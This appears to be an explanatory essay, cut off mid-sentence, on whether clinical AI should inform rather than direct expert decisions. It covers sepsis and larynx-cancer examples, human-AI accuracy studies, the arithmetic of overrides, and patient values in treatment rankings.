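# Clinical AI that informs judgement without directing it, and whether the principle holds in other high-risk professions

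## The ways a system can take part in an expert's decision

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician makes the decision. It may estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate, suggest a diagnosis or propose a treatment. A common design principle is that the software should inform the expert's decision and not dictate it. Zhang (2025) adopts a version of this principle in which humans make the decisions and answer for them, and AI only assists, in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, a doctoral thesis that draws partly on work with airline pilots. Similar questions arise for control-room operators, judges, child protection workers and military officers.

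How much the principle rules out depends on what counts as dictating. An example from intensive care shows the range of possibilities.

### One patient, six forms of output

An invented patient, a 72-year-old woman weighing 70 kg, has pneumonia that has led to sepsis, a disordered reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can be fatal. She is in septic shock, meaning her blood pressure has fallen so low that her organs receive too little blood. She also has a history of heart failure. After a litre of intravenous fluid in the past hour, her blood pressure is still low and she has begun to need more oxygen. More fluid might restore blood flow to her organs, or it might collect in her lungs because her heart cannot pump it onward. The physician could instead start norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), but it can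 disturb the heart's rhythm.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international guidelines many intensive care units follow, suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for this woman. The campaign rates the certainty of the evidence as low and tells clinicians to take the individual patient into account. According to a summary of the European intensive care society's guidance, *ESICM 2025 guideline on fluid therapy in adult critically ill patients*, the 30 mL figure rested mainly on observational data rather than randomised trials.

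Studies of patients with heart failure conflict. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient* (Ward, Acharya and Loschner, 2026) reviews one study that linked each additional 250 mL of fluid in the first six hours to 12% lower mortality, and another in which deaths and discharges to hospice rose almost linearly with the volume given over the same period. Among patients whose heart failure had acutely worsened, other researchers found the best survival at 10 to 15 mL/kg in three hours. The invented patient has had about 14 mL/kg. Physicians choose the volume for reasons that also affect survival, so observational studies like these cannot establish how much fluid she needs.

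Practice varies accordingly. *An Evaluation of the Use of Aggressive Fluid Resuscitation* cites a survey in which 89% of physicians gave 30 mL/kg of fluid when the patient's heart was normal, while 39% gave less to patients with congestive heart failure. *Association Between Preexisting Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction and Fluid Administration* (Powell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,278 patients with sepsis, 884 of whom already had a weakly pumping heart. These patients had lower odds of receiving the full volume within six hours, but their heart condition was not associated with death in hospital.

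Suppose the hospital has a model trained on the records of earlier sepsis patients. It estimates this woman's risk of dying in hospital at 36% overall, 38% if she receives another litre of fluid, and 34% if she receives norepinephrine and no more fluid. These figures are invented too. The hospital can present this one computation to the physician in six forms.

| Form | What the physician sees | If the physician does nothing |
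|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk | Risk of death in hospital: 36% | Treatment stays as it is |
| Warning flag | A red banner, because the risk has passed 30% | Treatment stays as it is |
| List of options | More fluid, norepinephrine, or both | Treatment stays as it is |
| Recommended treatment | Start norepinephrine and give no more fluid | Treatment stays as it is |
| Default order | An order for norepinephrine that goes to the nurse in ten minutes, with a cancel button | The nurse starts the drug |
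| Locked order | The same order, with the cancel button disabled | The nurse starts the drug |

The mortality risk and the warning flag are descriptive advice, which states a fact, a risk or a finding and names no action. The recommended treatment is prescriptive advice, which names the action to take but lets the user refuse it. The default order is also prescriptive as long as the physician can freely cancel it. A list of options falls between the two categories because it names actions without recommending one.

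The locked order is a directive, an output that the user must carry out or is expected to carry out by the institution. A hard stop locks the order. Hard stops are software blocks that prevent an action until someone meets a condition or another person approves. This one prevents the order from being cancelled, and only the head of the unit can release it. Hard stops can also occur without directives. For example, the same hospital could program its ordering system to block all further fluid orders until the physician records a lung examination.

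Whether an output is a directive depends on how the institution treats people who depart from it, as well as on what the screen shows. If a hospital reprimands physicians who cancel default orders, those orders are directives in practice, even though physicians can cancel them. A plain recommendation can also become a directive once managers begin to audit departures from it. Legal definitions do not always draw the boundary between informing and directing in the same place.

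### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used scheme for classifying such systems. The model is meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent.

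In the example, all six forms depend on the software acquiring information, which it does by collecting the woman's blood pressure, laboratory results and fluid totals from her record. The mortality risk and the warning flag add only analysis. With the list of options, the software enters the selection stage but only narrows the choices. With the recommended treatment, it makes the selection, and the physician approves or rejects it. The default order extends automation to the fourth stage, because the order goes out unless somebody intervenes. With the locked order, the software takes over both selecting the treatment and issuing the order, although a nurse still connects the infusion.

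Parasuraman and his co-authors also held that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing part of it. Under the default order, the physician who used to write a prescription now monitors for one, with ten minutes to notice it and decide whether to stop it.

The scheme describes systems well but predicts less reliably what people will do with them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent some twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance there. Analysis can also be hard to separate from selection. Software that displays 38% beside "more fluid" and 34% beside "norepinephrine" has only analysed the options, but any physician who wants the lower number can infer a recommendation. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a display of this kind for sepsis and acknowledged in *Intelligent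 Reasoning Cues* that clinicians could infer a recommended plan from it.

### Three meanings of the principle

People who agree that a system should inform and not dictate may have different requirements in mind:

- **Freedom to refuse.** The expert may reject the advice.
- **No push.** The advice does not move the expert towards one answer.
- **Own reasoning.** The expert, and not the system, works from the evidence to the decision.

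A system can meet the requirement of freedom to refuse and fail the other two. The physician can dismiss the recommended treatment with one click and without explanation, so he is free to refuse. But the screen pushes him toward norepinephrine by naming nothing else, and it leaves out that the two predicted risks differ by only four percentage points. The model has also weighed the patient's heart against her blood pressure before the physician sees anything. He can check the result or redo the work, but the system doesn't help him do either. Zhang calls this design recommendation-centric: the system supplies a finished recommendation that the human had no part in producing and often cannot work with effectively, particularly when it is wrong. The thesis explores the alternative of supporting the steps that lead up to a decision and bringing in recommendations, if at all, near the end.

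A system that makes no recommendation can still push an expert toward a choice. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud through four real sepsis cases, three with an AI display and one without. In one case, a man in his seventies had a rising need for oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid, and every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine gave them. Of the six who saw no display, one considered them. The groups are small and the displays carried other information, so the figures do not isolate the effect of mentioning diuretics. They also do not show whether the influence was good or bad. One physician said the drugs would not necessarily have come to mind at that point but seemed reasonable on reflection, so the mention may have served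 as a useful reminder.

A physician can also reason for himself without complete freedom to refuse. The hard stop that blocks further fluid until he has examined the lungs limits his freedom, but it ultimately favours neither fluid nor norepinephrine, and it makes him look at the evidence most relevant to the choice. A hospital that cares mainly about physicians' own reasoning might accept the hard stop and reject the recommendation, even though the recommendation has a dismiss button.

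In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose a 22-item questionnaire that separately measures influence (how far users felt steered), ownership (whether the decision felt like their own) and responsibility (whether they feel accountable for the outcome). They were still collecting data when they published the study design, which compares a single recommended diagnosis with two competing ones, each with its own supporting argument. Influence corresponds roughly to a push. Ownership, as they define it, covers both feeling free to choose and having relied on one's own judgement, so it doesn't separate freedom to refuse from own reasoning. The questionnaire measures what users feel, so it may miss steering that a physician doesn't notice.

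### What nuanced judgement consists of

Defenders of the principle usually say that some decisions call for nuanced judgement. The phrase is vague, but three distinct abilities give it content.

The expert may know facts outside the system's data. The model's records list heart failure as a past diagnosis. The woman's daughter tells the physician that her mother ran out of her heart tablets nine days ago and has slept upright in a chair since. This suggests that her heart failure is now acutely worse, in which case she may need much less fluid, according to the evidence Ward and colleagues review.

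Decisions also involve trade-offs between values. Two treatments may cause different kinds of harm, and the data cannot determine how much each kind matters to a particular patient. If a patient has told her family that she never wants to be on a ventilator again, a treatment that makes ventilation more likely is worse for her than for another patient with identical measurements. A model that ranks treatments by mortality alone does not account for that wish.

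Finally, the expert may have to choose under equipoise, when nobody knows whether any option is better than the others. If the woman receives the full 30 mL/kg and her organs are still short of blood, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, and lists heart failure among the factors to consider. Some specialised units work under equipoise much of the time. "There's actually no evidence for a lot of what we do," one intensive care clinician told Sivaraman and colleagues.

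Choosing under equipoise need not be arbitrary. Clinicians in that study often gave a small amount of fluid, perhaps 250 or 500 mL, and watched how the patient responded before committing to a treatment. Such a trial may be the most sensible next step for the invented patient, but it is not among the listed options. Software can be useful here without recommending anything. When the displays showed no meaningful difference between plausible treatments, some of the physicians were reassured and followed their usual practice with more confidence.

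### Reliance and bias

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An override is any decision that departs from the system's advice, so it may be under-reliance or a justified correction.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The physician would show it if he withheld fluid as the system recommended, although an ultrasound had just shown clear lungs and an underfilled heart. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or answer on a later judgement, even when the person does not accept it outright. A physician who would have put the woman's risk at 60% from a bedside assessment may say 45% after seeing the model's figure of 36%, even if he distrusts the model.

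Over-reliance and under-reliance are easy to count when the right answer is known. Zhang uses the standard method, which compares each decision with the correctness of the advice, and describes its weaknesses. Following a system that is nearly always right can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Chance also affects outcomes. If the physician follows the recommendation and the woman dies, her death does not prove the advice wrong, since the model's estimate was that 34 in every 100 such patients would die. Decisions are harder to score under equipoise, because no right answer is known. Zhang partly avoided this problem by choosing tasks with definite answers. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that counts of over-reliance are most trustworthy for decisions that depend least on nuanced judgement.

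### The principle as a testable claim

These terms make the principle testable. The claim is that experts making high-risk decisions that need nuanced judgement will decide better with descriptive advice, or support for their own reasoning, than with a single recommendation or a directive. When a right answer exists, deciding better means following fewer of the system's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its right ones. When no right answer is known, it means making choices that better fit the patient's circumstances and wishes, without worsening survival or other outcomes.

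The claim that experts decide better when a system informs them without directing them would fail if prescriptive advice led to better decisions, if descriptive advice misled experts just as often, or if the time experts spent on their own reasoning outweighed the benefit. The evidence partly contradicts this claim, including some of the clinical experiments that compare forms of advice directly. Some people instead hold the principle because they think a grave decision should be the expert's own, whatever the effect on accuracy, and no measurement of accuracy can refute that view.

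## What expert judgement adds to an accurate system

One defence of the principle starts from what experts know. It has three steps:

1. Experts hold relevant facts that the system lacks.
2. They can tell when those facts should change the answer.
3. Leaving them the decision therefore improves outcomes.

This argument from knowledge is about accuracy, so evidence can count against it.

Evidence that experts improve with AI advice is not enough to support the argument. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies showing such an improvement, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so they could have improved by following it every time. Legal and ethical reasons aside, it is hard to see why a person should be involved in such cases. Catching the system's errors is a good reason to involve an expert only if the expert and the system together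 are more accurate than the system alone.

### Facts the system does not have

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical with statistical prediction in the 1950s, gave the best-known example of a fact that a formula leaves out. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, and making it more accurate on ordinary evenings would not improve its prediction for tonight.

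The septic woman's missing heart tablets are a clinical version. Only her daughter mentioned them, so the model's estimates take no account of them.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, looked for signs that emergency physicians routinely use such facts when deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the gut or send them home. A common risk score uses nine inputs to estimate which of these patients need a hospital bed. The researchers paired patients whose nine values were as close as possible. They then made many copies of the data, tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the physicians' two decisions. If the physicians used only the information in the nine inputs, their real decisions would fit the patients' needs about as well as the shuffled ones. The real decisions fitted better, by more than chance would explain.

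In the paper's notation, *X* stands for the recorded inputs, *Ŷ* for the physician's decision and *Y* for whether the patient turned out to need admission. The researchers tested the hypothesis *Y* ⟂ *Ŷ* | *X*, which means that among patients with the same inputs, the physician's decision carries no further information about the outcome. They found strong evidence against it.

Yet the risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. Alur and his co-authors use a simple model to explain how both findings can be true. Suppose the outcome is *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise, where the expert can observe *U* but the algorithm cannot. The algorithm estimates *X* precisely. The expert registers only whether *X* and *U* are each above or below average, and does so somewhat inconsistently. If *X* varies a great deal and *U* only a little, she loses far more accuracy by judging *X* roughly than she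 gains by observing *U*, so she predicts less accurately than the algorithm even though she has information it lacks.

This is good evidence that experts know relevant facts, but the score had only nine inputs. A model that reads the whole record, including the free-text notes, might recover some of what the physicians knew, though not what nobody wrote down. The researchers also had to judge afterwards who had needed admission. If being in hospital makes a patient more likely to receive treatment that then counts as proof of need, the physicians' decisions would look better informed than they were.

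### Knowing when a fact should change the answer

A broken leg is an easy case because the fact is certain, it almost certainly keeps the person from going to the cinema, and it seldom happens. Most clinical facts are harder to use. An expert who knows about the missing tablets, for instance, still doesn't know how much fluid the woman can take. An expert who treats every unusual detail as being as decisive as a broken leg will override a good system far too often.

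Experts have a poor record on this kind of judgement. In 1954, Meehl reviewed the roughly twenty studies then available and found hardly any in which clinicians predicted better than a statistical formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two methods. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

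Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview with the patient. This counts against the argument from knowledge, because an interview is where an expert might learn of something like the missing tablets. A common explanation is that people gather information well but combine it badly. A formula gives each fact the same weight every time, whereas human judgements shift for reasons unrelated to the case. Alur and his colleagues mention a study in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

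These comparisons set clinicians against formulas, so they do not test the arrangement the principle recommends, in which a clinician sees the formula's answer and departs from it only when there seems to be a reason. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) comes closer to testing it. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

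Measured by Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, the combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 on average. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). However, the combinations beat both by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was more accurate.

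One set of experiments in the analysis shows the split clearly because it kept the interface, pool of participants and level of AI accuracy the same across tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying images of birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself.

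Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, the case for expert control weakens as systems improve. An expert who is more accurate than the system can gain by using its output selectively, but the same expert may reduce accuracy once the system becomes more accurate than she is. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference across the experiments.

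The participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and the results varied widely for reasons the analysis only partly explains. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and attributes the poor average to experiments designed with too little regard for how people learn. This objection is serious, because someone who never finds out which overrides were right has little chance of getting better at them. It is less reassuring for hospitals, where physicians often learn late, or never, whether they were right to reject advice.

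### Physicians with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, along with their usual reference works, while the other half had only the reference works. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

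The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two points, but it could plausibly have ranged from a loss of four to a gain of eight. GPT-4 alone, run three times on the same cases, had a median score of 92%.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
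| Diagnostic cases (score, not accuracy) | 92% | 74% | 76% |

The trial does not establish that the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists several explanations that Goh's team proposed, including ineffective prompting, anchoring on a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions, and notes that the trial tested none of them. Dismissing a correct suggestion is a bad override, but a physician who prompted the model poorly may never have received the correct suggestion. When the researchers ran the model alone, they used a prompt they had refined beforehand.

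A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a better result. In it, 92 physicians worked through five cases about how to manage a patient's care, which is closer to the fluid decision than diagnosis is. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. So physicians can benefit from a model in work that calls for judgement. But because the comparison was with physicians who had no model, we can't tell from it whether they added anything to what the model would have produced alone.

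### The comparison in 2026

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these trials are best read as history, but more recent reviews report similar results. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. The source is very probably a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes as covering 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care and finding that teams outperformed both members less often than expected. Clinicians in those studies did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

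The seven-point gain supports giving clinicians AI, but it doesn't support giving them the last word. If the AI alone had scored ten points higher than the clinicians, a team that gained seven would have scored three points lower than the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at studies that compared clinicians alone, a language model alone, and the two together. They found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone, but they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

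Some AI systems can now work through a whole case. In June 2026, a team led by Jakob Kather in Dresden described one of them, an AI agent called MIRA, in *Nature*. According to The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, MIRA can question a patient, order tests and choose treatments inside a simulated hospital record system, with more than 85,000 possible actions. Hindustan Times reports that it correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, against 78.1% for physicians. TU Dresden, the team's university, adds in *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) that the treatment decisions were safe and in line with guidelines. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that MIRA's underlying language models were already outdated at publication, so a current version might do better.

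The cases came from real emergency patients, but the patients in the test were simulated. Nature Asia's press summary, *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル*, explains that a second AI agent played the patient and gave answers that matched the history in the clinical notes. This removes most broken-leg cases from the test. If the septic woman's case were in the set and no clinician had written down the missing tablets, the simulated patient could not mention them, however skilfully a physician asked, and there would be no daughter in the corridor to ask instead. Everything happened in text, so nobody could notice that a patient looked grey or was struggling to finish a sentence.

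The notes also contain a good deal of expert work, because a physician chose which questions to ask the original patient, decided which answers mattered and recorded them. Clinicians likewise selected and summarised the cases in the trial by Goh and his colleagues. Goh and his colleagues warned against using its results to justify diagnosis by a model without physician oversight, partly because the trial did not measure skill in interviewing patients and collecting data.

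Simulation can also inflate physicians' performance, since it spares them the interruptions and fatigue of a night shift. The MIRA result therefore does not show whether physicians or the AI would gain from a move to real wards. It does make it harder to claim that physicians reason better than AI from the same written facts, at least for the conditions in the test. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that MIRA matched or exceeded doctors in many of those conditions but not all.

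Better diagnosis does not guarantee better health. In a 2026 trial in Kenya, mentioned by Hindustan Times, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams but usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

### The arithmetic of overrides

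Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to admit a patient, and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An expert sees every answer and overrides 150 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the system was wrong.

If the expert is right in 90 of the 150, she corrects 90 errors and spoils 60 right answers. The total rises from 900 to 930, so accuracy is 93%. If she is right in only 60, she corrects 60 errors and spoils 90 right answers, and accuracy falls to 87%. In general:

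accuracy with overrides = *a* + *r*(2*p* − 1)

Here *a* is the system's accuracy, *r* is the share of cases the expert overrides, and *p* is the share of those overrides that are right. The expert improves on the system when *p* is above one half.

To break even, the expert must be right in half of her overrides, which is hard because the system is wrong in only one case in ten. If she picked her 150 cases at random, about 15 of the overrides would be right and accuracy would drop to 78%. She has to find a group of cases in which the system errs five times as often as usual.

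In the losing example, she catches 60 of the system's 100 errors and wrongly rejects only 90 of its 900 right answers. This lowers accuracy, even though most people would call it good judgement, because the system gives nine right answers for every wrong one. To raise accuracy, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and here she is only six times as likely.

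The more accurate the system, the more selective an expert must be in overriding it. To improve on a system that is 98% accurate, she must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Such a system makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, so an expert who still overrode it 150 times would lower accuracy to 87% even if she caught every error. This may partly explain why the combinations that Vaccaro and her colleagues studied did worst where the AI outperformed people. In the hotel-review task, where each review was either fake or genuine, the fall in accuracy from 73% to 69% means that, for every hundred reviews, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

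When a question has more than two possible answers, an expert can improve on the system's accuracy even if fewer than half of her overrides are right. She and the system can both be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose 60 of her 150 overrides are right, 50 replace a right answer with a wrong one and 40 replace one wrong answer with another. She adds a net 10 right answers, and accuracy rises to 91%.

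Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose that in all 150 overrides, physicians admit patients with gut bleeding whom the system would have sent home, and only 60 of those patients needed a bed. Accuracy falls to 87%, but 60 people who might have bled at home are in hospital, along with 90 who were admitted unnecessarily. Many physicians would accept that exchange. Whether they should depends on how bad each kind of error is, which accuracy does not measure.

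### What must be measured

A hospital that wants to defend the physician's control on grounds of accuracy first has to compare the system alone, the physician alone and the physician with the system on the same kinds of patients. It needs to do this in ordinary practice, where physicians can talk to families but are also tired and busy. The physician with the system has to be more accurate than the system alone as well as the physician alone.

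Measuring what physicians add requires tracking how often they override the system and how often they are right when they do, separately for different kinds of case. Average accuracy can hide weak spots. One sepsis model, for example, did worse in complex cases, so overrides might help there and do harm in routine ones. The count must also include wrong advice that physicians followed, which a log of overrides leaves out. Assessing judges who depart from a risk score would require the same measurements.

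It can be difficult to tell whether a physician was right to override the system. A later scan may settle a diagnosis, but treatment decisions are harder to judge because nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. A trial could answer the question for groups of patients by randomly assigning them the physician's choice or the system's when the two disagreed. Such a trial would be ethical only under equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which choice is better.

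The hospital should also compare letting the physician override the AI with other ways of using what he knows. He could enter the missing tablets into the record and have the model recalculate. Physicians and AI could also give independent answers, which a fixed rule would combine. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that pooling human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results because the two make different mistakes, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* explores whether people can improve the joint decision even when they are less accurate than the machine. One condition is that they are more confident when they are more likely to be right. If methods like these proved more accurate than leaving physicians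 free to override, the physician's knowledge would be a reason to consult him on every case, but not to give him the final decision.

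## The values inside a recommendation, and who owns the decision

A second defence of the principle would stand even if the system were always right about the facts:

1. Recommending an action means weighing its likely outcomes against each other.
2. Patients and clinicians may weigh those outcomes differently.
3. A decision that rests on weights the decider has not endorsed is less that person's own.

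This argument from values is about whose priorities a decision serves.

*How do patients make decisions in the context of a multidisciplinary team*, a study of four cancer centres in the north of England, points out that several treatments are often available for head and neck cancer. The best one depends on how much the patient values controlling the tumour compared with keeping speech, swallowing and appearance.

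A hypothetical singing teacher has cancer of the larynx, or voice box. Removing her larynx would give her about eight years of life without her natural voice. Radiotherapy would spare her voice and give her about six years. An AI system reports both figures, and both are correct.

Let *w* be the value to her of a year without her voice, as a fraction of a year with it. Surgery is better for her when 8*w* > 6, or *w* > 0.75. One way to estimate *w* is the time trade-off, in which a person says how much time in good health they would accept in exchange for a longer time in worse health. If ten years without her voice seem as good to her as six with it, her *w* is 0.6. Surgery is then worth 4.8 years with her voice, compared with six for radiotherapy. For a retired bookkeeper with the same cancer and a *w* of 0.9, surgery is worth 7.2.

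A system that ranks treatments by survival sets *w* at 1 for everyone, so it recommends surgery to both patients. That recommendation is wrong for the teacher, even though the system has made no factual error about her.

Weights matter less when the options are further apart. If radiotherapy offered only two years, surgery would be better for anyone whose *w* was above 0.25, which probably includes most people. The argument from values is therefore strongest when the options are close or do very different kinds of harm.

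### Blame, explanation and ownership

The third step of the argument depends on what makes a decision someone's own. To explain this, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility in *Owning Decisions*. Accountability concerns who deserves blame or praise, and it normally requires that the person knew what she was doing and had control over it. Answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision. Attributability concerns whose decision it was, meaning whose value judgements it expresses, as a lenient judge's sentences express leniency.

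One person often, but not always, has all three. A manager may take the blame for a decision that an employee made. A physician who carelessly follows an opaque system may deserve blame for the result even though he cannot explain the treatment.

Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter with many applicants for one job. If she read the applications herself, she would look for diversity, sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills first, and be wary of workaholics. The choice would express her character as a recruiter. But she is short of time, so she uses software that ranks the candidates. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a candidate's commitment to gender balance. If she follows the ranking without understanding the reasons for it, she has technically made the decision, but it is less her own.

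Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and that the user has not endorsed. The gap can exist even if the candidate is excellent. It can also exist if the software's built-in values happen to match Susan's, because she had no insight into its priorities.

That last claim is debatable in medicine. If the singing teacher gets radiotherapy, she keeps her voice whether her physician understood the system's priorities or was lucky. But a lucky physician cannot explain to her why the treatment suits her and has no reason to expect the same luck with the bookkeeper.

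Meaningful human control, a standard best known from debates about weapons, also requires a system to respond to relevant reasons. Zeiser notes that the standard does not specify whether those reasons must be the decision-maker's own. He considers three remedies that address this gap more directly: users could endorse the system's values, users could adjust those values, or the system could give only descriptive advice.

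Endorsement requires users to know what the values are, and the usual methods of explaining a model's output don't tell them enough. A heat map can show which part of a scan influenced the output, but not whether it was reasonable to rely on that part. Some systems have no explicit values to show. Zeiser describes a neural network that learned to predict which treatments physicians would choose for patients with breast cancer, with each predicted probability also serving as a recommendation score. Such a network reproduces past physicians' trade-offs without recording what they were or why anyone made them.

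Knowing a system's overall goal may not be enough either. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who prefers a longer life to comfort because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. Her physician, Bob, favours chemotherapy. A system trained to maximise years of life seems to fit her priorities, but it might recommend palliative care, which aims at comfort, perhaps because it estimates that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. Without the system's reasons, Bob cannot tell whether its recommendation serves her wish.

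### Adjusting the system to the patient

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall developed the idea of adjustable values in *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019). The paper discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system whose ranking of cancer treatments reflected length of life, whatever the individual patient cared about. McDougall warned that such fixed and hidden values could bring back paternalism, with the computer replacing the doctor as the one who knows best. Physicians and patients might also forget that the ranking contained a value judgement and treat it as the correct answer.

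McDougall thought that discussing a patient's wishes after the list appears is too late, because the patient's values should produce the ranking. She called for value-flexible AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's priorities. This goes further than older value-sensitive design, which mostly builds in values that a whole group shares. In the larynx example, a value-flexible system would use the teacher's answers about her voice to arrive at a *w* of 0.6 and put radiotherapy first, while it would put surgery first for the bookkeeper.

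In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that Watson only advised, and that the clinician and patient still decided. He also argued that machine learning could take account of patients' differences better than overworked oncologists do, and that human doctors had always been able to frame a patient's choices. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

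Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions shows that the patient is free to refuse, but a ranked list of options still depends on someone's judgement about how much each value should count. His point about personalisation is closer to McDougall's proposal than to an objection to it.

He also raised a more difficult problem, which is that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. If the teacher sees only that surgery has dropped to second place, she cannot tell whether it works badly for her cancer or whether her answer about her voice lowered its rank. A system could reduce this confusion by showing the predicted outcomes separately from the ranking. A ranking by survival alone isn't purely medical either, because giving her voice no weight is also a value judgement.

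Medical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s, makes this separation. It first estimates the probability of each outcome and then gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that obtaining the utilities is the hard part. Asking each patient takes time, and the answers can change with the wording of the question. Analysts therefore often use average scores from population surveys, which may not fit the individual patient. With an average *w* of 0.8, the recommendation for the teacher would be surgery, as it would with a *w* of 1.

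Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose testing whether such systems help by measuring value-congruence, or how well choices match what patients care about. They borrow the measure from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people compare treatments. Witteman, in *Clarifying Values*, concludes from a meta-analysis that these aids should include an explicit method for working out what matters to the patient. The review suggests considering multicriteria decision analysis, a method that scores each option on several criteria and weights the criteria by importance.

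### Telling a language model what the patient wants

Language models seem to offer an easier way to adjust the values, because a physician can type in the patient's wishes. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a healthy but short 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone, and told it to answer as his physician, as an insurance company and as his parents. The three answers differed, although the medical facts were identical. Being able to change the model's perspective this easily could help the boy, but it could help an insurer just as much if the insurer wrote the instructions.

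*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how far GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 change their advice when a patient states a preference. It used two short cases drawn from notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

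Basu ran each case 13 times on each model, once without a stated preference and 12 times with a different statement from the patient, for 104 runs in all. The statements covered six subjects, with two opposite views on each:

- involvement in the decision
- quality against length of life
- willingness to take risks
- the burden of treatment
- cost
- natural or conventional remedies

Each model had to recommend a treatment and rate its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu measured the size of the response as:

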